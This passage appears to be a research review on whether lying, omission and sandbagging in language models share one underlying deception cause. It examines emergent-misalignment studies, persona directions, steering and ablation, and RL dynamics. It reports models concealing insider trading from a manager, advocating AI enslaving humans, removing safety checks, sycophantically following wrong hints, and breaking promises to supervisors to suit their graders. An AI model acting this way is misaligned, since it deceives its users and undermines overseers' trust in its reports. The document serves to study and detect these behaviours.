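The proportionality test assumes that each score rises in a straight line with η. Rates of bad behaviour can't do this indefinitely, because they can't go below 0% or above 100%. Suppose a model shows a behaviour whenever an underlying tendency passes a threshold, and the tendency varies between prompts along a bell curve. Fine-tuning then shifts the tendencies behind two behaviours equally, by half a standard deviation:

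| Starting rate | New rate | Rise | Share of available room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 19 points | 0.38 |
| 2% | 6% | 4 points | 0.04 |

The two behaviours respond equally to the hidden change, but neither measure shows this. EMERGE's measure, in the last column, makes the discrepancy worse.

This matters for deception, which already occurred in 40% to 70% of responses before fine-tuning. Deception had by far the largest average shift on EMERGE's scale, at 0.429 compared with 0.254 for hallucination. But it rose by only about 21 percentage points on average, less than anti-human sentiment, discrimination and toxic content. Domingues and colleagues found that using percentage points hardly changed the number of dimensions, which became 1.67. However, the example shows that both scales can hide equal effects, so getting similar results on both is limited reassurance. Researchers could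 instead convert the rates to the scale of the underlying tendency before comparing them.

The judges' cut-off creates a similar problem. EMERGE counts a response as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100. A 10-point fall would reclassify few responses for a behaviour that usually scores 90, but could reclassify many for one that usually scores 35. Domingues and colleagues tried 15 combinations of cut-offs and found that the overall ranking of models hardly changed, but the ranking could stay the same even if the proportions between behaviours changed considerably.

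EMERGE also scores refusals differently for different behaviours. It counts a refusal to give dangerous information as good behaviour, but leaves out refusals to answer deception questions. Training that only made a model less likely to refuse could therefore increase its score for dangerous content without much effect on its deception score, and a researcher might mistake the difference for evidence of separate causes.

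These problems do not explain the contrast between Gemma and Llama. Their hallucination rates before fine-tuning were similar, at 23% and 18%, so both could have risen a lot. Gemma's rate stayed almost the same by either measure.

### Outputs that only look deceptive

A deception score may not measure deception at all. Shkolnikov imagines a system that tosses two coins. The first decides whether it announces that it will trade on insider information, and the second decides whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the system will trade and won't admit it. An observer who saw only those cases might call the system deceptive, but it had no intention of misleading anyone.

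Biasing the coins would make the system look deceptive more often without adding any deceptive mechanism. If each of the two coins landed on the bad option 90% of the time, the system would look deceptive in 81% of cases. Fine-tuning could similarly make a language model give one kind of answer more often, regardless of what that answer led the user to believe.

Shkolnikov names four mistakes that researchers can make when they infer a mechanism from behaviour:

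| Mistake | What researchers observe | What they wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred commitment | A model reports a secret choice when asked | It had made the choice before the question |
| Selection misattribution | A model gives a false answer | It favoured that answer over the true one |
| Utility misattribution | A model favours a false answer | It does so because misleading someone brings an advantage |
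| Emergence misattribution | A model deceives when this brings an advantage | It devised the strategy independently |

The earlier experiment in which models secretly chose a number concerned the first mistake. To study the second, Shkolnikov showed Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B an equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about it. The probabilities a model gave to "Yes" and "No" showed which answer it favoured before one was randomly sampled.

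The sampling settings often made a false answer impossible. Where one was possible, about a fifth of the sampled answers were false, even though the models usually gave the true answer a higher probability. Changing the sampling settings could therefore change the measured rate of lying without changing the model's internal state. Comparing the probabilities of the true and false answers avoids this problem.

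### Does it matter whether the recipient already knows?

Shkolnikov changed what the recipient knew to test whether misleading someone contributes to a false answer. The models played Alpha, a trading system that receives a confidential tip about a merger and buys shares. A manager called Amy then asks whether Alpha had inside information. In one version, Amy knows only what is in Alpha's report, while in the other she has already seen the tip, so hiding it cannot mislead her.

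When Amy didn't know, the probability of a concealing answer was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen. The wording of the question made a large difference:

| Model | "No" conceals the tip | "Yes" conceals the tip |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | +59 points | +8 points |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | +25 points | +1 point |

Amy's ignorance may have made the models more likely both to conceal the tip and to answer "No" to any question. If these effects add together, concealment accounts for about 33 points in Gemma and the shift towards "No" for about 26. The effects reinforce each other when "No" conceals the tip and nearly cancel when "Yes" does. A shift towards "No" can't explain the whole result, because it would have reduced concealment in the second column.

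The experiment is good evidence that the information about Amy affected the answers, but weaker evidence that the models were responding to the chance to mislead her. When Amy knew about the tip, the prompt stated that someone had told Alpha about the merger before it was public. This repeated the true answer to her question, which alone might have made honest answers more likely. Shkolnikov ran a follow-up on the role of Amy's beliefs, but the results were inconclusive.

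Other versions changed Alpha's goals. Telling Alpha to maximise returns made concealment more likely, even when concealment would lose money. For Gemma, on questions where "No" concealed the tip, the increase was 12 points when concealment protected the gains and 3 points when it forfeited them. We would expect the first increase if the model were deceiving Amy for profit, but not the second. The models may have associated a profit-seeking trader with secrecy, whether or not secrecy was profitable. This result is tentative because the models often failed questions that checked whether they understood the payoffs.

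Shkolnikov also compared giving Alpha a reason to conceal the tip with telling it how to conceal it. Adding an explicit instruction to attribute the trade to public analysis increased concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Much of the deception in such scenarios may therefore come from following instructions. Deception of this kind can still harm the recipient, but it might not involve the internal state that drives uninstructed deception.

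These experiments measured a single behaviour, so they can't show whether different kinds of deception share a cause. But changing what the recipient knows would be a useful treatment for a proportionality test. Researchers could give a model chances to lie, omit information and sandbag, and vary whether the recipient already knows the truth, without restating it in the prompt. If the model has a deception state in the strict sense, all three behaviours should change in proportion to their loadings, while honest mistakes should stay the same.

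## Removing or adding a shared internal direction

Fine-tuning changes many parts of a model at once, so it is hard to tell which part altered a behaviour. Researchers can make a narrower change by removing one direction from the activations (ablation) or adding it (steering). If lying, omission and sandbagging all came from one deception variable with its own direction, removing that direction should reduce all three and adding it should increase them.

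### What each test can show

Ablation removes a direction to test whether it is necessary for a behaviour. When Ghosh ablated truth directions in models playing a scholar from 1500, most of the false answers remained, so the directions were not necessary for those answers. Steering adds a direction to an unaltered model to test whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour.

A direction can be sufficient to produce lies without being necessary for them. If a model lies whenever either of two internal signals is active, adding either signal produces lies, but removing one leaves the other able to produce them. A direction can also be necessary without being sufficient, as when a lie requires both signals.

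Any large change to the activations can disrupt a model, so researchers compare the direction with random directions of the same size. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used two further controls. One shuffled the labels on the examples that supply the direction, which kept the method the same but destroyed the direction's meaning. The other used random directions that disrupted unrelated answers as much as the real direction did. Across 109 settings, the real directions shifted behaviour by an average of 0.124 on the paper's scale, while all three controls stayed near zero. According to the paper, even this result doesn't show that a direction is the model's only representation of the behaviour.

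*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) also requires the effect to reverse. If one direction makes a model favour Paris over Tokyo, the direction for Tokyo should do the opposite, and random directions should do neither.

Researchers also have to check that the model's answers still make sense and that it keeps its other abilities. If ablation stops the model from lying only because the model can no longer hold a conversation, the direction may have nothing to do with lying.

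A failed test can also be ambiguous. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works better when the examples used to compute a direction all shift the activations in a similar way. If a direction averaged over many kinds of dishonesty has little effect, each kind may have its own direction, with the average matching none of them well.

### Emergent misalignment and the persona explanation

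Most of the relevant experiments concern emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow bad data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to eight unrelated questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. It was also more likely to deceive.

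Similar misalignment did not appear when users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model's broad behaviour depends on what the code implies about its author's intent. They say the underlying cause is an open question. One of their hypotheses is a common-cause model, in which the same internal features drive many harmful behaviours, so training that strengthens a feature for one behaviour strengthens it for the rest.

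The effect is less general than the 20% figure suggests. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions the original researchers had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment in just two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In GPT-4o, they found a larger increase in deception (23.1 percentage points) than on their general test of alignment (13.4 points). They suggest that handing over insecure code without disclosing that it is insecure may itself be close to deception. If so, the training may have taught deception directly, and the extra increase would not be evidence of a shared cause.

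In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of emergent misalignment by splitting GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features and finding those that became more active after fine-tuning on bad data. They steered with 1,000 of these and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding any of the ten to the original model made it misbehave, and subtracting them from the fine-tuned models reduced their misbehaviour. When steering, they allowed at most 10% of answers to be incoherent, a limit that *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) also used with smaller open models.

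The most powerful feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others respond to sarcasm. The researchers' explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text. Bad advice is more likely to come from a malicious or sarcastic character, so fine-tuning on it strengthens such a character, along with its other habits.

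Wang and colleagues also describe 2025 work by Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who found a single direction with similar effects. They computed it by subtracting a fine-tuned model's average activations on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding this direction to the original model made it misaligned, and removing it from several different fine-tuned models made them behave better.

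### A persona subspace from before the fine-tuning

A direction taken from a misaligned model might be a by-product of the training that misaligned it. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, avoided this problem by looking for the persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any such training. The model processed each response twice, once after a prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the writer as cautious. The response was identical both times, so the difference in activations came from the prompts.

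Nadaf repeated this for medicine, finance, sports and code, and summarised the differences in each field as a subspace of four directions. On a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical), the four subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average. Random subspaces would overlap by about 0.0008 (4/5,120), because the activations have 5,120 dimensions. The shared part overlapped by only 0.182 with a similar subspace for writing style, so most of it was not style.

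In the main experiment, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice. After ordinary fine-tuning, 27.7% of the model's answers on other subjects were misaligned. Nadaf then repeated the training while removing the persona subspace from the activations at every step. The rate fell to 0.0% across 2,100 answers, and the answers became more coherent. When Nadaf instead removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, the rate was 27.5%. Nadaf stopped removing the subspace before testing the models, so the result reflects what they had learned without it.

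To test whether the main persona direction was enough to cause misalignment, Nadaf added it to the original model, which had not been trained on the bad advice. At five increasing strengths, the misalignment rate was 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, with at least 98% of answers coherent. Random directions of the same size produced no misalignment. At the next strength of the persona direction, the measured rate fell to 5.4%, but fewer than 5% of answers were coherent, so the drop could be mistaken for an improvement without a coherence check.

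These results are impressive given that Nadaf fixed the subspace in advance. But removing it from a model that had already learned the bad advice cut misalignment by only 36%, with a plausible range of 17% to 52%. The persona may be necessary for learning to misbehave but only partly responsible for the misbehaviour afterwards. Removing a subspace may also be less effective after training, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

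### What else the removal took away

Nadaf had hoped that the model would still learn to give risky financial advice, but the share of financial answers that followed the training fell from 90.2% to zero. That share comes from the same alignment judgements as the main result, and anything that made all the answers better would have lowered it, so the fall is not independent evidence of damage. The fall does mean that the experiment did not separate the broad misbehaviour from the narrow behaviour that the training taught.

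The removal may also have left the model unable to represent any character. Nadaf did not test whether it could still write a villain's lines when asked. A different intervention, which limited weight changes during training, did reduce the ability to portray a capable wrongdoer. If the same happened here, the absence of misalignment would be weak evidence for a variable specific to misalignment, because the model would have lost a more general ability to play characters.

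The random control has another weakness. On average, four random directions out of 5,120 contain only about 0.08% of an activation's squared length, and the persona subspace contained much more. Removing any four directions that the model uses heavily might therefore have had a similar effect, and Nadaf acknowledges that the study lacked a control for this. The persona subspace also overlapped considerably with the direction for the model's usual assistant character. In a related control, Nadaf excluded the overlapping part and repeated the experiment, and the misalignment rate was still zero.

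All of these results come from one model, and insecure code barely affected it. Nadaf's own fine-tunes on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% when the same code came with an educational purpose. Betley and colleagues found the opposite. The first training step did push the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers when the code had no educational purpose, as expected. But a first step on harmless conversations pushed it harder still, so you can't tell bad data from good by the size of the push.

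### Removing a direction and steering away from it

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested a misalignment direction in other sizes of Qwen2.5. They also took the direction from one 32-billion-parameter model and added it to another that shared only the same original training. Misaligned answers rose to 2.83%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is small, but it shows that the direction has some influence outside the model it came from. Removing a model's own direction after the model was trained on bad medical advice had a larger effect, cutting misalignment from 21% to 10%.

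Steering away from the direction during training on that advice raised misalignment from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model, and from about 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-parameter model. Matched random directions did not raise it.

The difference between ablation and steering may explain this. Ablation sets an activation's score along the direction to zero, however high it was. Steering away only subtracts a fixed amount, such as 2, which training can offset by raising the underlying score by 2. When the researchers stop steering, the model keeps the higher score. This would account for the increase even if the direction contributes to misalignment. A developer trying to suppress a deception variable during training would face the same risk.

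### Directions that fail to transfer

If emergent misalignment had one cause, different kinds of bad data should produce similar directions. Soligo and colleagues found that they did, with cosines mostly above 0.8. But their data consisted of medical, financial and sports advice, which all have the same question-and-answer form. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared a wider range of data in two 32-billion-parameter models:

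| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

In the fourth row, only the format changed and the content stayed the same, so part of what looks like a misalignment direction must reflect the format. Changing the format of the training data without changing its content also reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

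Li and colleagues then tried removing directions from an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. We would expect little change if the two directions were unrelated. The insecure-code direction may also have carried something that restrained the medical model. Or removing it may have disrupted the model more generally, which the comparison can't rule out because it doesn't include a random direction. Either way, a developer could not rely on a direction from one misaligned model to repair another.

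Li and colleagues also argue that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a generally evil persona. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the activations for each test question were from the average for the training data. After fine-tuning, the closest questions tended to produce the worst answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and "evilness" across 12 combinations of model and data. When they instead told models to act evil, distance had no consistent relationship with the answers.

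This is good evidence against a persona that is equally active everywhere, but a common cause can also be more active in some situations than others. Zhang and colleagues could also predict from activations before fine-tuning which questions would produce misaligned answers. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spread more readily to the same task, such as tutoring, in a new subject than to a new task in a similar subject. A persona that became active mainly in situations similar to those in its training would produce all of these patterns.

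The low cosines are harder to reconcile with the persona explanation. Nadaf found that code shared most of its persona subspace with the other three fields, whereas Li and colleagues found that training on insecure code produced a separate direction. Both results could hold if a model has a shared representation of reckless writers but training on insecure code makes little use of it. Nadaf's successful removal concerned financial advice, so it doesn't show that removing the same subspace would prevent misalignment from code.

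Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found more evidence that misaligned models share internal components. They studied *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, in three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked 368 heads in each copy by how far each moved the activations towards that copy's misalignment direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. If the rankings were unrelated, the expected number of such heads would be 5 × (5/368)², or about 0.001.

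Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those from the original model:

| Training data | Misaligned answers before | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

They also swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between copies. On average, the swapped outputs restored 59% to 119% of the heads' original effect on which of two answers a model favoured. The heads therefore seem to do similar work in all three copies. But these tests used only nine prompts, and all three copies were trained on advice, the kind of data on which Li and colleagues also found similar directions. The copies also started from the same model, so the three heads might be important after almost any fine-tuning.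 However, replacing the five heads from the medical copy had almost no effect on a model trained on good medical advice, which is evidence against this possibility.

### What would the direction represent?

Even if further experiments confirmed that one persona direction is behind all emergent misalignment, it would not be a deception variable. It would be a common cause of insults, reckless advice and perhaps lies, but a reckless adviser may sincerely believe the advice, and openly insulting a user doesn't deceive them. Nadaf's prompts contrasted recklessness with caution and didn't mention honesty.

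Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence that deception can separate from the broader persona. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding answers that cheated on tests. The model scored 0% on their general misalignment test, but it became more likely to do three other things: claim answers that it needed unavailable tools to find, remove safety checks, and invent facts about events after its training. They then looked for features that had become more active and added them to the original model:

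| Feature added | False claims about tools | Removal of safety checks | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | No increase | Increase | Increase |
| Deception | Increase | Increase | Increase |
| Descriptions of crimes | Increase | Increase | Increase |

The "deception" feature is strongly active in conversations where one character lies to another. It is the closest candidate here for a deception variable, especially as the toxic persona feature did not increase false claims about tools. But the feature for descriptions of crimes also increased all three behaviours, and it increased the removal of safety checks the most. Wang and colleagues added the features in preliminary experiments. The results suggest that adding a feature can be enough to increase these behaviours, but they don't show that the cheating model needed any of these features to deceive.

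The ten features for emergent misalignment differed in their effects too. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas one of the sarcasm features increased factual errors. This fits Domingues and colleagues' finding that models with the same overall misalignment rate can behave very differently. It also shows why a single misalignment score, such as Nadaf's, can't identify what a direction represents. A deception direction should change lying, omission and sandbagging without affecting insults or honest mistakes, so researchers would have to score each of these behaviors separately.

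### Could a network react in the same way?

A direction can control many behaviours without being their common cause. Suppose that, in the mutualism example, one direction affects the limits for lying, omission and sandbagging. Strengthening it would raise all three tendencies and removing it could lower them all, while changing a random direction would do neither. The direction would pass the tests for necessity and sufficiency, even though the tendencies also strengthened one another.

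A direction can affect several behaviours without corresponding to anything they share. In the earlier example where each behaviour combined two of three features, no feature was active in all three behaviours. Yet steering along the direction (1, 1, 1) would increase all three behaviours, because each behaviour's direction has a cosine of 0.82 with it. Ablating this direction would reduce the activation along each behaviour's own direction by 0.82², or two-thirds. A researcher who saw these results could easily conclude that the behaviours shared one deception variable.

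Removing a whole subspace is even weaker evidence for a single deception variable. Nadaf removed up to four directions at each of three layers, which could include separate directions for several tendencies. The steering experiment is more specific because it added only one direction at each layer. It also rules out one network explanation, that the tendencies strengthened one another during fine-tuning, because the model had received no bad training. But one added direction could still have acted on many separate tendencies at once.

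Researchers could test this by removing the directions in a subspace one at a time. If one direction carries a common cause, removing it should reduce lying, omission and sandbagging in proportion to their loadings. If each tendency has its own direction, removing one should mainly affect one behaviour, though others that depend on that behaviour might also decline a little, as in the mutualism example. The result would depend on how researchers divided the subspace, because infinitely many sets of four directions span the same four-dimensional space. They would need to choose the directions using one set of behaviours and test them on another.

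## How dishonest tendencies change together over time

Experiments on a finished model can show how its dishonest tendencies are connected, but not how they became connected. The order in which the tendencies grew during training is separate evidence. In the common-cause model, a rise in the hidden variable η raises every indicator at once, in proportion to that indicator's loading, so lying and omission reach the halfway point of their increases at the same time.

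Mutualism predicts that a change in one tendency will affect the others after a delay. In the earlier example, lying, omission and sandbagging had each settled at a level of 5. If a change in training suddenly raises the limit for lying by 1, lying starts to grow immediately, but omission grows only in response to the growth in lying. If all the growth rates are equal, omission has completed only 13% of its eventual rise when lying has completed 44% of its own.

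Training could also strengthen several dishonest tendencies that have no connection inside the model, because each tends to accompany high reward. They would then increase together even though no shared deception variable drives them and none of them strengthens the others.

A delay alone doesn't establish mutualism, because a common cause can affect some indicators later than others. An infection may cause a fever days before a cough. Similarly, a model might become generally deceptive but be unable to omit information effectively until it has learned what its graders check.

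### Does the general factor strengthen during childhood?

Psychologists have tested these predictions on intelligence. If abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because gains in one lead to gains in others, the general factor should be weak in young children and strengthen as they grow. Gignac (2014), in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory*, looked for this pattern in test scores from 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. Gignac measured the general factor's strength using *omega hierarchical*, the share of the variation in total scores that the factor explains.

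Omega rose only weakly between the ages of 2.5 and about 10, and much or all of the rise seemed to come from differences in how many subtests each age group took. If every pair of subtests correlates at 0.5, for example, omega is 0.75 for three subtests and 0.91 for ten. The average loading on the general factor, which doesn't rise just because there are more subtests, showed little or no increase with age. Gignac concluded that the data failed to confirm mutualism, but warned of important limitations.

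A supporter of mutualism has two good replies. First, children of two and a half have already been learning for years, so their abilities may have become correlated before the youngest group took the tests. The test that van der Maas and colleagues proposed concerned infancy. Second, the equations don't require the correlations to keep rising. In the example with three tendencies, multiplying every limit by the same number multiplies every final level by that number and leaves the correlations at 0.5. If limits rise slowly through childhood and abilities keep up with them, children can improve greatly while the general factor stays equally strong. The result therefore counts against a version of mutualism in which most of the interaction happens after early childhood, but not against mutualism as a whole.

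### Does one ability help another to grow?

Following the same people over time tests the interactions more directly. In 2017, Rogier Kievit and colleagues reported on 785 people aged 14 to 25, most of whom took vocabulary and reasoning tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People who started with better vocabulary gained more in reasoning, and vice versa. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a general-factor model. Kievit and colleagues later found similar effects in younger children.

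This is better evidence for mutualism than a correlation at one point in time, but a common cause could still produce it. For example, a general ability might grow fastest in people who already have a lot of it. Reasoning measures that ability imperfectly, so a person's vocabulary would give extra information about it, and therefore about how much their reasoning will improve. Good schooling could have the same effect by raising vocabulary early and reasoning later. Statistical models can allow for test errors and measured influences, but not for every unmeasured one.

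With a language model, researchers can largely avoid this problem by training randomly chosen copies differently and testing them at each stage.

### How reinforcement changes a trait

Much of the later training of language models is *reinforcement learning* (RL). A model writes several responses to a task, a grader scores them, and an update makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives an equation for how any trait changes during RL.

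Let s be a response's score for some trait. For lying, s could be 1 if the response contains a lie and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's level, T, is the average of s over the responses the model might write. Let ω (omega, unrelated to Gignac's measure) be the factor by which an update multiplies a response's probability. If a response's probability goes from 2% to 3%, its ω is 1.5. The probabilities must still add up to 1 after the update, so the average of ω, weighted by the old probabilities, is 1.

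After the update, each response counts ω times as much as before, so the trait's new level is E(ωs). The change is:

ΔT = E(ωs) − E(s) = E(ωs) − E(ω)E(s) = Cov(ω, s)

The middle step only multiplies E(s) by E(ω), which is 1, and the result is the definition of a covariance. A trait becomes more common if the responses that show it are reinforced more than average, whatever the reason.

So far, each response has kept the same trait score. If the score itself changes by Δs during the update, the new level is E(ω(s + Δs)), and the equation gains a second term:

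ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ωΔs)

This is the *Price equation*, which George Price published in 1970 to describe evolution. The first term is called selection and the second transmission. The transmission term is zero for lying, because whether a text is a lie doesn't depend on which version of the model wrote it. The term may not be zero for a probe's reading, because training can change the direction in which a model represents something, and the probe will then give a different reading for the same text. The average reading could therefore rise entirely through transmission, with no change in how often the model lies.

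### Two tendencies that rise together without a link

The equation makes it easy to see how reward can produce correlated tendencies. Suppose that a model leaves failed tests out of 20% of its reports and flatters the user in 20%, and that the two are unrelated. Graders happen to give higher marks to reports with either feature. One update has these effects:

| Report | Before | ω | After |
|---|---|---|---|
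| Neither | 64% | 0.69 | 44.4% |
| Only omits failed tests | 16% | 1.39 | 22.2% |
| Only flatters | 16% | 1.39 | 22.2% |
| Both | 4% | 2.78 | 11.1% |

Reports that omit failed tests have an average ω of 1.67. For a yes-or-no trait, the covariance is the trait's level times the amount by which this average exceeds 1. Omission therefore rises by 0.2 × 0.67, or 13 percentage points, from 20% to 33%. Flattery also rises to 33%, and a second update of the same strength raises both to 50%.

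Across the three stages, the average rates of omission and flattery are perfectly correlated because the graders' taste affects both, not because of anything inside the model. Within each stage, the model flatters the user equally often in reports that omit failed tests and reports that don't. A researcher who compared only the average rates could easily infer a deception variable.

Something like this happens with features inside real models. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked features whose average activity rose and fell with reward during training. Most of them concerned layout. One that responds to paragraph breaks correlated with reward at 0.93, and one that marks the boundaries between reasoning steps did so at 0.92. Mathematically, these two features must correlate with each other at 0.71 or more. If both had been labelled "dishonest", a reader might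 have taken the same correlations as evidence of a shared cause.

### When following a hint pays

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on sycophancy. They trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a suggested answer in each prompt, such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. In different versions of the training, the suggestion was correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and a comparison version had no suggestions. They ran each version three times.

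To measure sycophancy, they gave the model 512 questions, each with two different wrong suggestions, and counted how much more often it chose a wrong answer when the prompt suggested it. The model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in one of the three runs with 50% accurate suggestions, two of the three at 75%, and two of the three at 90%. The effect stayed near zero when suggestions were less accurate or absent. Averaged over the runs in each version, the total change implied by the Price equation was within 0.016 of the measured change.

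The experiment shows that rewarding only correct answers can produce a strongly sycophantic model. It is a less clear example of a trait that is merely correlated with reward, because sycophancy itself increased the reward, at least until the model learned arithmetic. The questions had four options, so following a suggestion that was right half the time beat guessing, which was right a quarter of the time. A simulation in the same paper gives a clearer example. A hidden "quality" determined the reward, and the trait was correlated with quality but had no effect on it. The trait still rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative.

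The close fit is also limited evidence about causes. The Price equation follows from the definition of an average, so it holds whether a model has one deception variable, a network of tendencies or neither. A good fit mainly confirms that the researchers sampled enough responses. Soubki and colleagues call the equation an accounting mechanism and don't claim that it can forecast training. A developer can use it to show that lying rose because reinforced responses contained more lies, but not to explain why those responses contained more lies.

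In a second experiment, the researchers applied it to 15 internal features in the twelfth layer of another Qwen model. They let training change only the later layers, so the same text always gave the same reading and the transmission term was zero. Features that initially accompanied reward generally became more active, and those that accompanied failure became less active. Most of the change happened within the first three to five updates.

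### Small early differences

Runs with identical settings ended very differently in the sycophancy experiment. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, suggests one reason. It describes a toy model in which two strategies earn the same reward and a third earns less. Training reinforces a strategy more often when the model uses it more often, so whichever of the two better strategies is more common at the start becomes even more common and eventually dominates. If they start equally common, the outcome depends on chance, because the model may happen to sample one more often in the first few updates.

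The two strategies could also be two motives for the same behaviour. A model might complete a coding task because it aims to help or because it aims to score well. If both motives lead to equally good code, the reward can't favour either. Geodesic shows runs that look identical throughout training but behave differently in new situations.

These are simulations with three options, and Geodesic stresses that they don't prove the same thing happens in language models. But if it does, chance differences between runs would be useful evidence of whether dishonest tendencies are linked. A developer could repeat the same training 20 times. If lying and sandbagging are unlinked and each depends on separate chance events early in training, runs that end with a lot of lying should be no more likely than others to end with a lot of sandbagging. If they are more likely, something connects the two, because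 every run would have the same graders and tasks.

### Reward-seeking at different stages of training

Training might also teach a model to aim at reward itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. By contrast, a tendency that merely accompanies reward can spread in a model that has no concept of a grader.

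A reward-seeking model and an honest one behave identically when the grader rewards honesty. To tell them apart, the researchers changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning two copies on different sets of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other stated the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

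They applied this method to copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of an RL run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding tests, the models' tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose on average during the run. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, the models' tendency to side with one over the other changed little. The rise therefore seems to be specific to graders, rather than a result of later models learning more from any document, although it varied between tests.

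The result may not apply to all models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat it on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after RL, and didn't find the effect. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* suggests that safety training might have led models to favor the developers' wishes, and adds that some of the wishes in the documents were odd, such as a strict policy on quotation marks. The second objection applies less to the promise-breaking test, where the developers wanted honesty.

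### Why a general strategy might spread

An informal model called *Physics of RL* gives a reason to expect reward-seeking. If a model reasons about reward in a share p of its responses, its average reward on a task is:

p × (reward when it seeks reward) + (1 − p) × (reward when it uses skills specific to the task)

Reinforcement raises p as long as seeking reward works better than the specific skills, but those skills also improve and may catch up. The hypothesis is that more varied training tasks make reward-seeking more likely to stay ahead. Suppose a developer divides 10,000 updates equally among 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets 100 updates of practice, whereas a habit of working out what the grader wants could benefit from all 10,000. This advantage depends on the habit carrying over between tasks better than the tricks do.

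*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework separates and measures the training pressures that make a trait more common. The researchers tested it on several RL set-ups.

The argument about varied training would apply to any dishonest strategy that works on many tasks. A model might therefore begin RL with several separate dishonest tendencies and finish with one general strategy that has replaced them. If so, whether dishonesty has a common cause could change during training, and a result from an early version of a model might not hold for the released one.

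### Is reward-seeking a rival common cause?

Reward-seeking could make lying, omission and sandbagging rise together if a model believed that its graders rewarded all three, so it is an alternative explanation to a deception variable. But it would also make a model more honest whenever the model believed that graders rewarded honesty, as the late copy of o3 did when it kept its promise 91% of the time. The effect of reward-seeking on each behaviour therefore depends on what the model believes graders reward, whereas a deception variable has positive loadings on dishonest behaviours.

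A belief about the grader and a deception state could also work in sequence. Believing that the grader rewards finishing by any means might switch on a deception state, which then produces the broken promise. A variation on the experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers could teach a model that its grader penalises false statements but not omissions, and rewards finished tasks. A model that only seeks reward should then lie less and omit more. If the belief acted only through one deception state, lying and omission would have to rise or fall together.

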